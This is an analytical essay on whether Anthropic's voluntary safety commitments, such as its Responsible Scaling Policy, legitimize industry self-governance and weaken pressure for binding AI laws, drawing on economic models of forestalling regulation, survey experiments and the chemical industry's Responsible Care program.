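# Whether a responsible frontier lab legitimizes industry self-governance: the case of Anthropic

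## What the argument claims

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of a small group of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main rivals are OpenAI and Google. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees, who said they wanted to put safety first. Since 2023 Anthropic has published limits on its own conduct that no law required. Critics argue that a company that visibly restrains itself gives legislators a reason to let the whole industry do the same, so that laws come late and weak, if at all. Anthropic and its defenders reply that its example makes legislation more likely.

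### A careful company at the front

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave the fullest account of why Anthropic exists. He had come to think that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that people were wrong to treat that risk as fixed. If so, a company that chose well could lower the risk from its rivals' models as well as from its own.

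Amodei calls the mechanism the "Race to the Top". He means that Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and let market pressure spread them, not that it should build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. For example, other companies might adopt a safety technique that Anthropic publishes, or engineers might choose Anthropic over another employer because of a practice it is known for. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he reports that after a few such conversations the other companies "become much more interested" in it. The evidence for this is his own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for staff. His plan also included arguing in public for "appropriate societal guardrails", so he saw a role for law as well as example.

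Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, it also speeds up the field. Anthropic tried to manage this problem early on. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race. The race began anyway, but the delay helped Anthropic's reputation. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that many people in the AI-safety community found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings, and that they took the delay as a sign that he put safety ahead of money. That credibility is central to the dispute, because a reputation that can influence rivals may also reassure legislators.

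### Terms, and the law as it stands

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to, and that it can normally withdraw. The standard example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, which links the capabilities of the company's models to the safeguards it says it will apply. Anthropic calls the RSP "our voluntary framework" and issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026.

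Self-governance means that companies set, check and enforce the rules on their own conduct, alone or jointly. The Frontier Model Forum, through which the large developers share safety practices, is a joint example. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, says that enforcement under self-regulation rests on reputation, contract and pressure between companies, with no government action behind it. By that standard, the American securities industry is not self-governing. Its firms write and police their own rules through a body called FINRA, but as Lawfare points out, the government must approve those rules and can change them.

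A binding rule is a legal requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. For example, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic endorsed the bill and called that threshold "an acceptable starting point".

Legitimization means making self-governance look acceptable to those who could replace it with binding rules, whether or not the company intends this. A forum author writing as simeon_c (2023) gave an early example in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, objecting to the policy's name. If experts put the chance of catastrophe from a class of models at 1%, the author argued, calling the continued growth of those models "responsible" misleads policymakers about what the policy has achieved.

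Forestalling is voluntary action by companies that prevents, delays or weakens a binding rule. (Economists call it preemption, a word that in American AI policy usually refers to federal law overriding state law.) It differs from legitimization, which concerns what policymakers believe and can occur without affecting the law. The closest thing to an alleged case involving Anthropic dates from October 2026, when the company was circulating a draft federal bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused the company of "sapping the political will for more meaningful efforts". The example fits the definition imperfectly because a bill is itself a proposal for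 a binding rule, and because Merchant infers the loss of political will from how little the bill would require. A clearer case would be a legislature shelving a bill because companies had adopted their own code.

As of December 2026, there are few binding rules on frontier AI. California has SB 53, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. No federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier models. Under a 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to models before release, but BBB National Programs, in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, distinguishes such review from real oversight. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary. Federal officials can still coerce a developer. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026),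 in June they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable and Mythos, after Amazon warned them of a way around Fable's guardrails, and they imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took the models offline entirely. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc". In the European Union, the AI Act places binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models, and Just Security notes that these cover Anthropic's Mythos.

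### The four premises

Critics seldom set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. Anthropic's conduct leads policymakers to believe that frontier developers can govern themselves.
2. That belief reduces the pressure for binding rules.
3. Self-governance does not deliver what binding rules would.
4. Anthropic's help in getting rules made does not offset the loss.

If all four hold, Anthropic's good example leaves frontier AI under weaker rules than it would otherwise face, and the public less well protected.

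Premise 1 jumps from one company to an industry. A senator may admire Anthropic and distrust the rest of the industry. Gleave gave the reason for judging the two separately when he told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." Admiration for Anthropic could even count against self-governance if it makes the other companies look negligent. So evidence that policymakers think well of Anthropic supports the premise only if they also generalize from Anthropic to the industry.

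Premise 2 is a claim about what would have happened if policymakers had not felt reassured. It holds only if they had the power to regulate and would have used it, or used it sooner.

The comparison in premise 3 has to be with rules that a real legislature would pass and a real agency would enforce, which may be a good deal weaker than the rules critics would write. The premise still has solid support. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six, because developers revise them unilaterally and no institution can compel a developer to comply. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges. *Beyond Training* gives a more mechanical reason.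 It compares how far four political scenarios would support a range of technical measures for overseeing AI, and finds that self-regulation would support them least. Three of the measures cannot work under pure self-regulation because each needs a trusted outside party to vouch for the result, and there is no such party.

Premise 4 requires weighing the regulation Anthropic may have helped prevent against the regulation it has helped pass, and the two are hard to compare. How far a new transparency law makes up for a lost licensing law depends partly on how likely the licensing law ever was, which leads back to premise 2. It also depends on whether the rules Anthropic supports constrain Anthropic. A critic can accept that the company has helped to pass laws and still give it little credit if those laws mostly require what it was already doing. But even if the first three premises are true,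 the conclusion could still be false if Anthropic has done enough to support regulation.

### Two other charges

Critics of Anthropic's position often conflate this argument with two others. The first is that the company's safety claims are insincere. The most prominent version is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised in November 2026. Its signatories range from the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build AI systems that improve themselves. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center also accuses the company of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The lobbying charge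 bears on premise 4, while the other charges concern whether Anthropic is what it claims to be. *The MisAnthropic Statement* does not list legislators among the audiences for the safety branding, though its preamble mentions the company's "political ambitions".

The other charge is that Anthropic speeds up AI development. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerators* makes this case against the founders, and Amodei has conceded part of it by admitting that a leading company accelerates the field. But faster progress may well increase the pressure to pass laws. ChatGPT alarmed regulators in a way that years of warnings had not. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable". His main example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security.

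A company can legitimize self-governance even when it acts in good faith and without haste. Suppose it sincerely believes in its safety policy, follows it fully and pays for outside tests. A legislator with many other problems reads the test reports, sees that the safeguards work, and turns to something else. The legislator has an accurate view of the company, but may be wrong to conclude from its good behavior that the industry needs no law. The company's honesty makes that conclusion more tempting. Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows how this could happen. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model so that they could find their weaknesses before attackers did. The article in Just Security welcomes that choice but warns that "relief is not the same as security", because a government had depended on a company's goodwill where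 it should have had the force of law.

A company can legitimize self-governance only if some people believe it is sincere. This is awkward for the critics, because the more policymakers accept *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the less true premise 1 becomes.

### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023, and by October simeon_c was already making the argument, predicting that companies would push governments to adopt a weak form of such policies. Policymakers would struggle to tell the weak form from an ambitious one, since the difference lay in details that nobody had quantified, and they would probably accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. simeon_c proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and attaching a notice that they were unfit as public policy. The forecast was about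 this type of document in general, and it covered the evaluators who promoted the idea as well as Anthropic.

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the economic argument for premise 3. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they held that companies "can and will" discard such policies once they become inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who fund frontier models leave little choice but to maximize profit. Their argument also makes any reassurance legislators take from the policies more dangerous, since the policies would fail just when they were needed.

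Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is the clearest case of a critic who grants good faith. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but still objects to letting the industry "shape the contours of its own regulatory system". Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation on risk assessment, auditing, embedded outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Karpf's better point is that Anthropic favours the rules that suit it. This is a worry about regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated firms, and it belongs under premise 4.

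Anthropic has said from the beginning that its policy should not replace law. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, he called RSPs a prototype for regulation and said they were not intended as a substitute. Anthropic's *Policy recap Q4 2023* repeats the point. Although these statements settle what the company intended, legitimization does not depend on intent, and the statements cannot show what policymakers concluded.

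The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the idea of RSPs, gave the fullest reply in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He expected RSPs to make effective regulation easier by informing regulators about existing practice and developing procedures that many kinds of regulation need. He also expected them to "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". Here he applied the critics' own word to caution, which a legislature can then demand of everyone. In most discussions of voluntary policies he had seen, the likely alternative was less action, which directly challenges premise 2. He also said that he was no expert on policy, and that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought RSPs made regulation harder. One commenter answered that RSPs create "a perception of safety" and support regulatory capture.

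Despite the tone of the debate, the two sides mostly agree on premise 3, and hardly anyone here defends self-governance as an adequate end state. Christiano wrote that voluntary action by companies is not enough. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, the evaluation group that helped shape the idea, says that "we expect voluntary commitments will be insufficient" to contain the risks. The two sides disagree about premises 1, 2 and 4, which are claims about how politics works.

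Part of that disagreement is about timing. Replying to simeon_c, a commenter argued that putting RSPs into law early would make better rules easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep creating chances to legislate. simeon_c thought that dangerous systems would arrive before governments had time to revise a weak first law. An inadequate first law would do little harm and might teach regulators something if more chances followed, but a great deal would be lost if a legislature had only one chance before the danger arrived and used it on a company's own template.

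## How a careful company could weaken pressure for binding rules

Premises 1 and 2 are true only if Anthropic's conduct changes what particular people believe or do. This could happen in at least five ways. Some require a legislator to trust Anthropic, while others would influence even officials who have no opinion of the company's character.

### From good conduct to weaker law

The simplest possibility is that people see less need for a law. Voters, campaigners or legislators would have to believe that voluntary safeguards already deal with much of the danger, and to believe it of the whole industry. Thomas Lyon, an economist who helped to build the standard model of forestalling, describes the effect in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). When an industry regulates itself in a coordinated way, politicians and the public may conclude that it has solved its most urgent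 problems and that their effort is better spent elsewhere. If this is happening in AI, support for legislation should fall after companies announce safeguards, and officials should relax their scrutiny. (Survey experiments in other industries point both ways: voluntary programs reduced demand for regulation in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, while Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that corporate action can increase it.)

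Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that environmental regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had committed to police themselves. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean compliance records, but there was none for facilities with worse records. Those regulators seem to have judged each facility on its own history, which suggests that officials could reduce their scrutiny of Anthropic without doing the same for its rivals. They would have grounds for treating the companies differently, since the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index gave Anthropic a C+, the top grade, and xAI a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

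Opponents of regulation could also cite Anthropic as proof that law is unnecessary. They need not believe this themselves if it persuades undecided legislators. If they were using this argument, Anthropic's name would appear in testimony, veto messages and speeches against bills. A Lawfare contributor who thinks policymakers are rushing into AI regulation comes close, citing Amodei's support for a "judicious and evidence-based approach" and his complaint that "some of the least sensible voices" had dominated earlier debates. But the article uses Amodei's reputation as a moderate to argue for waiting, and does not present Anthropic's safeguards as a substitute for law. Other opponents treat the company as an enemy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) accuses it of "begging" for government intervention. Critics who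 say this would find it awkward to present Anthropic as evidence that the industry does not need regulation.

A third possibility is that legislators act, but treat what a leading company already does as the most they can reasonably demand. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the third version of Anthropic's RSP, describes the conditions for this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In his experience, policymakers "care enormously" about which practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does. When he helped develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, he hoped that company practice would become a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, company practice might be the most that regulation could achieve. He now thinks regulation has not come close to requiring specific ambitious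 safeguards, or pauses in development.

If company practice is acting as a ceiling, we would expect laws to follow the companies' published policies and stop where those policies stop. But a legislature with little appetite for regulation might pass the same law, so settling the matter would take evidence that legislators who wanted more accepted less because a company's policy was available as a template. Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own roadmap, so a legislator can see that the company thinks safety requires more than it has promised to do alone. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, hoped that critics would use the published policies to show lawmakers where requirements should be stronger. *Responsible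 Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* was less hopeful that a weak framework would be strengthened later, and objected that nobody had shown a framework improving substantially within a few years.

Depending on the company for information and expertise could weaken rules even if officials dislike the company. A government that cannot evaluate the most capable models itself has to ask the people who built them, and it will naturally turn to a company that publishes a lot and answers questions. In *The case for targeted regulation* (2024), Anthropic conceded that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify" whether any AI company was following its own safety policy. Just Security describes the US government as "dependent on, and exposed to" Anthropic after Mythos, and blames the administration's failure to consider regulating the most powerful systems. If dependence weakens rules,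 we would expect agencies to adopt the company's definitions and tests and to hesitate to penalize it. Officials showed little hesitation over Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but they were acting on a warning from Amazon, so they still depended on a company for information.

Finally, Anthropic's signature could make a weak pact look credible. For this to reduce pressure for binding rules, observers would have to infer from the company's reputation that the pact has substance, and officials would have to offer it in place of legislation. Officials would then probably advertise the signature, and bills would probably stall while the government gave the pact a chance. Such pacts are already a large part of AI policy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and that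 these remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Rost notes that the companies could be held to account only through their own reports.

It is hard to say how much one signature adds when the largest rivals sign too. People might learn more from a refusal, because a pact that the industry's most cautious company would not sign would look weak. In his Cato Institute article, Lyon also gives a reason to doubt that voluntary pacts prevent laws. He argues that American governments tend to create voluntary programs when political resistance has already blocked something stronger. The Clinton administration, for example, turned to voluntary energy programs in 1993 after its proposed energy tax failed. But he also thinks such programs do some harm, because companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect a lenient program to follow its defeat.

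### The economics of forestalling

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the first of these possibilities by adapting the economics of market entry. In ordinary entry models, an established firm deters competitors by making entry unprofitable. Here the potential entrants are citizens, who have to spend time and money to influence politics, and firms deter them by giving them part of what they want in advance. The paper's data on toxic chemical releases suggest that firms do respond to the threat, since they cut releases as membership of conservation groups grew.

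A simplified version has one condition. Citizens campaign for a law only if

*p* × (*V* − *s*) > *c*

where *V* is the value of the law to them, *s* is the value they believe voluntary safeguards already provide, *p* is the chance that the campaign succeeds, and *c* is its cost.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to citizens, and a campaign for it costs 30 and succeeds half the time. Without voluntary safeguards, the campaign has an expected gain of 50, or 20 after costs, so citizens campaign. Now suppose companies adopt safeguards that citizens believe are worth 45. The law would add only 55, so the campaign's expected gain falls to 27.5, which is less than its cost, and citizens stop campaigning. The companies have avoided the law by adopting safeguards that citizens believe are worth less than half as much. In this example, any perceived value above 40 would have been enough.

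Whether the public gains depends on what the safeguards are actually worth. If they are worth 45, the public gets 45 for certain instead of an expected 20. If they are worth 10, it gets 10 and is worse off. If they are worth 30, the public is better off than if the companies had done nothing, but it would have kept campaigning had it known their true value. It could then have expected 35, which is the 30 it already had plus half of the remaining 70, minus the cost of the campaign.

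Lyon and his coauthors concluded that forestalling regulation is unlikely to harm the public. This holds in the example if citizens' beliefs are accurate, since they stop campaigning only when stopping serves them better. Lyon adds that if the companies' efforts prove inadequate, citizens can use the resources they saved to campaign later.

The result changes if only one company acts. Suppose one of five equal firms adopts its share of the safeguards, adding 9. The law would still add 91, so the campaign's expected gain would be half of that, 45.5, well above its cost of 30, and the campaign would continue. It would continue even if four firms acted, because their safeguards would add 36 and the campaign's expected gain would still be 32. So a single careful company cannot forestall a law in this example unless citizens mistake its 9 for an industry's 45. Premise 1 requires them to make this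 mistake by generalizing from Anthropic to the industry.

However, Anthropic's strategy is to get other companies to copy it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one. If they all provided equally good safeguards, the model would predict less campaigning, but the public could still be better off. The danger is that they publish similar frameworks without providing similar safeguards. Karnofsky admits that the RSP's third version requires Anthropic to publish risk reports and safety roadmaps but does not force it to make them good, and that other companies could adopt similar policies and do little. He expects outsiders to compare the documents and press for better ones. If outsiders only count the frameworks, they may credit the industry with 45 when it has provided 10. This seems to me the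 most plausible way for Anthropic's example to do harm, and it can happen only if the Race to the Top partly succeeds.

With the same numbers, a law that required all five firms to do only what one already does would add 36. Even if it were certain to pass, it would be worth only 6 after a campaign costing 30, whereas an even chance of the full law is worth 15.5. Citizens should settle for the weaker law only if campaigning for it costs less than 20.5.

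In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) extend the analysis over time and include activists who boycott firms directly. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays regulation. When no regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and this activism benefits activists and harms firms. The effect reverses when a regulator is active, because firms then restrain themselves to keep public rules away. If this applies to AI, a voluntary policy is more likely to displace a law now, when American legislators are considering bills, than in 2023, when they were doing little about frontier models.

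### What the model leaves out for catastrophic risk

These economists were mostly thinking about pollution, which is much easier to measure than the chance of a disaster that has not happened. Suppose good safeguards keep the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and poor ones allow 1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99.9% with good safeguards and 99% with poor ones, so the public can learn almost nothing from such a year about which kind it has. Even ten years in a row without one are only about 9% more likely with good safeguards. Citizens could keep believing that safeguards are worth 45 long after their real value had fallen to 10.

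Citizens may also be unable to repair the harm by campaigning later. Lyon's reassurance that they can do so holds for a polluted river, which a later law can help to clean up, but not for a disaster that kills a large part of the population or leaves nobody able to control the systems responsible. In Egorov and Harstad's model, delay has to be weighed against lower administrative costs. If such a disaster is possible, delay risks harm that no later rule can repair.

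The example also assumes that each firm's safeguards add to overall safety. This is roughly right for accidents. If five companies are equally likely to cause one and the first becomes perfectly safe, a fifth of the risk disappears. But the assumption is wrong for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model, so even four careful companies out of five may achieve very little. Just Security describes the extreme case of a company that releases its model's weights, the trained parameters, after which nobody can withdraw the model. For risks of this kind, a law that covers everyone is almost as valuable when a few companies behave well, so well-informed citizens should keep campaigning for one.

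The model also assumes that firms have already paid for their voluntary safeguards, as they would for a filter on a chimney, whereas much of what frontier developers offer is a promise about what they will do later. A company can weaken or drop such a promise after it has stopped a campaign. Axios reported that reviewers for the July 2026 safety index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Rost adds that when one company weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

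Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the commitments to pause were worth little. He does not believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, anyone reassured by those commitments had overestimated *s* from the start, and dropping them corrected the mistake. This is a reasonable defense of the revision, but it also supports the critics' account of the years before it. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

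Finally, the people who decide whether to campaign are only some of those at risk. An American voter may weigh the danger to Americans and ignore the danger to everyone else. American campaigns would then stop too early, given the danger to people worldwide, even if voters judged the safeguards perfectly.

### From good conduct to stronger law

A careful company could also increase the pressure for rules, by making a law more valuable or more likely to pass, or by making the campaign for it cheaper. The best-developed argument is that the company shows that safeguards are affordable. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, firms that are better than their rivals at using a cleaner but more costly technology exceed existing rules. The government does not know how much compliance costs, so it takes this as a sign that the cost is low and responds with tougher regulation.

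Lyon's example is DuPont, the leading producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999, and by June 1990 governments had agreed to end production by 2000. Many people credited DuPont with motivating the tighter standard, although the company also stood to gain from raising its rivals' costs. Lyon thinks politicians may find such an example more credible than any lobbying.

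For this to work in AI, legislators who worry about hurting the industry have to see Anthropic's safeguards as evidence that such measures are practical for other companies. If they do, we would expect them to cite its practice when defending a bill as workable. Anthropic's experience supports the argument for some safeguards and undermines it for others. Karnofsky believes that the RSP made the company's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help, in the areas of chemical and biological weapons, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. He sees no plausible way to protect models from theft by state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so tightly that the effect would be similar. A legislator could fairly conclude that other companies can manage protection against jailbreaks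 but not against state-backed theft.

Removing the commitment to pause also sends a mixed signal. Karnofsky expects some regulators may dismiss the companies' stated safety standards as "cheap talk" because the companies do not plan to meet them unilaterally. Others may conclude that they cannot leave safety to the companies. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true and the overall effect on regulation is unclear.

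In 3BL Media's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are "Green?"*, Lyon and Maxwell describe a tradeoff for companies with low compliance costs. Substantial self-regulation does more to reduce the risk of regulation, but it also reveals that the company can comply cheaply, which makes it a target for stringent enforcement if a law passes. A careful company's safeguards might therefore reassure people and make regulation less likely, while exposing the company to stricter enforcement if regulation comes.

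A careful company can also help the case for binding rules by splitting the industry lobby. Opponents find it harder to say that a rule would ruin the industry when one of the industry's leaders supports it. This works only if the company breaks with its rivals in public and legislators care that the industry is divided. If it were working, one would expect frontier developers to testify on opposite sides of a bill, and perhaps some opponents to change their position later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI within five weeks, and that the proposals were remarkably similar. Anthropic may have drawn the others toward its position, but Washington had also twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in that period, which gave all three companies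 a reason to prefer predictable rules to sudden orders.

Anthropic can also supply evidence of danger, which makes people value a law more. This is the clearest advantage of being at the frontier, since an outside critic cannot discover what an unreleased model can do. In April 2026 the company withheld Mythos Preview from release, and Goldstein's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* counts this among four episodes that show how central the company's models have become to American national security. Officials have to believe such warnings and see a law as the remedy. If they do, bills and hearings should follow the company's disclosures and cite them. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that when AI still looked like an ordinary technology, it had been hard to convince most policymakers of anything but a laissez-faire approach, so Anthropic and many other safety advocates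 had mainly sought policies that kept options open or gave the world better information. By this account, better evidence should let the company ask for more.

Evidence is often less decisive than it was with Mythos. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it felt it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was small. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomized trial. He calls this situation the "grey zone" and expects the company to spend a long time in it. A warning issued from the grey zone may persuade people who are already worried but look like a false alarm to everyone else.

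The most direct way to increase pressure for binding rules is to fund campaigns for them. In the example with safeguards believed to be worth 45, the campaign had an expected gain of 27.5 and a cost of 30. A donor who paid 3 of that 30 would make the campaign worthwhile again, so a fairly small contribution could revive a campaign that the safeguards had forestalled. But the donor may want a different law than the citizens do. If the donor's version were worth 70 instead of 100, it would add 25 to the existing safeguards, for an expected gain of 12.5. Citizens would not campaign for it even if the donor paid half the cost. Anthropic has funded political groups that support AI regulation. The best sign that this money strengthens pressure for binding rules would be those groups campaigning for requirements beyond what Anthropic already does.

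## Evidence from other industries on voluntary action and regulation

If premise 2 is true, people who hear about voluntary safeguards should want less regulation than people who do not. Researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly on environmental issues. There is also evidence from the chemical and nuclear industries, where companies facing public anger set rules for themselves.

### Experiments on demand for regulation

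Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University ran the experiments closest to the critics' argument. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, they tested whether modest voluntary programs reduce support for stricter environmental rules among voters, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. The experiments covered six issues, and one proposed law would have banned all plastic packaging for food and drink.

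Relatively modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter laws. The result for activists is the most worrying, because they would run any campaign for such laws and one might have expected them to see through a modest program. Because officials were also dissuaded, these programs could forestall stricter laws without voters noticing.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, explains that a program that covers every firm but requires little suits firms because it shields the whole industry from political pressure and no member loses ground to a rival that stayed out. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires a good deal of one company and nothing of the others. On this evidence, it should do little to forestall legislation by itself, as the economic model also implied,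 although the experiments do not rule out some effect when only part of an industry joins. A weak agreement among all the frontier developers would be a greater threat to legislation. It would also be fairly easy to arrange in an industry with so few companies, as the six signatures on the White House accord suggest.

Dana and Nadler tested the rival hypothesis that when a company adopts a contested practice, people recognize for the first time that the problem needs a law. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the project behind their article, gives the example of McDonald's, whose decision to give up eggs from caged hens could make its customers more or less willing to support a law against cages. In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announcing such a decision can increase support for a law requiring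 the same practice, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

The two studies asked about different kinds of law, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than anything the companies had volunteered, while Dana and Nadler asked about rules that would make all companies do what some already did. A company's good example could plausibly raise support for the milder law and lower support for the stricter one. For example, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes how the e-cigarette maker JUUL restricted sales of its sweet and fruity flavors to prevent a ban on all flavored products, or on all sales in shops. Someone impressed by JUUL's restraint might want its rivals to do the same but lose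 interest in either ban.

In AI, this would mean that Anthropic's published safety policy makes people more willing to require every developer to publish one, but less interested in requiring a license. Company practice could then become both a floor for regulation, as Holden Karnofsky hoped, and a ceiling, as critics feared. The two studies differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them. An experiment could test it by asking the same people about both kinds of law.

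### When critics answer back

In real politics, people who hear about a company's safeguards usually hear from its critics too. Kolcava tested the effects of both messages on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019, using the issues of disposable plastic in shops and carbon emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about the companies' voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes within about a year. A third read the same text as the second, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

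The accusation damaged the companies' reputation but did little to increase support for regulation. People who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. They were not significantly more willing to make companies report on their efforts, or to restrict disposable products and fuel-burning cars by law. The clearest exception was that the accusation raised support for compulsory reports from car importers by 0.27 points, compared with the group that had read only about the voluntary efforts. So attacks on Anthropic's sincerity, such as *The MisAnthropic Statement*, may lower trust in the company without much increasing support for legislation.

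The result may be different for AI. In the plastics case, the accusation made people feel more responsible as consumers, which Kolcava suggests may have displaced demand for government action. Consumers can buy less plastic, but they can do almost nothing about how a frontier developer secures its models.

Kolcava summarizes demand for regulation as

*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*))

where *L* is how much companies appear to be doing, *P* is how effective people think a further law would be, *M* is what they think further action by companies would cost, and *R* is their demand for the law. As *L* rises, *P* falls and *M* rises, and both changes reduce *R*. The second effect is new here, because the campaign model considered only how much a law would add. It fits what happened in the car experiment, where people who read the accusation expected regulation to cost consumers less, presumably because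 importers who had done little still had cheap improvements to make. Karnofsky's warning about what it would cost to prevent state-backed theft raises *M*, and so could discourage people from supporting a law even if they think the present safeguards are poor.

The results also differed by political leaning. Respondents on the left and those who cared most about the environment became less supportive of government action after reading about the voluntary efforts. The accusation did not raise their support above the neutral group's level. Support on the right rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

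Voluntary action therefore seems to have reassured the people most likely to press for a law. If the same holds for AI, Anthropic's influence would be greatest among people who already worry about AI, many of whom found Amodei credible in 2024. This effect would barely show in a national poll, but it could matter a great deal if those people would otherwise have campaigned.

Participants gave these reactions within minutes of reading short texts, whereas legislators decide on real bills, with real costs, after months of lobbying. Kolcava is cautious about applying the results outside the survey and doubts that short-run shifts in public opinion do much to control companies. He puts more weight on petitions and organized campaigns. He also recommends that public authorities set targets and attach enforceable provisions in case voluntary action fails. Such a law would make it harder for companies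 to forestall regulation by promising to act.

### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental program, was the kind of industry-wide effort that should be best at forestalling regulation. It began after a decade in which the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The most notorious accident of that decade, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites industry polls in which people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. As premise 1 requires, the public generalized from one company to the industry, but that company was the worst one.

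In October 1989, members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive.

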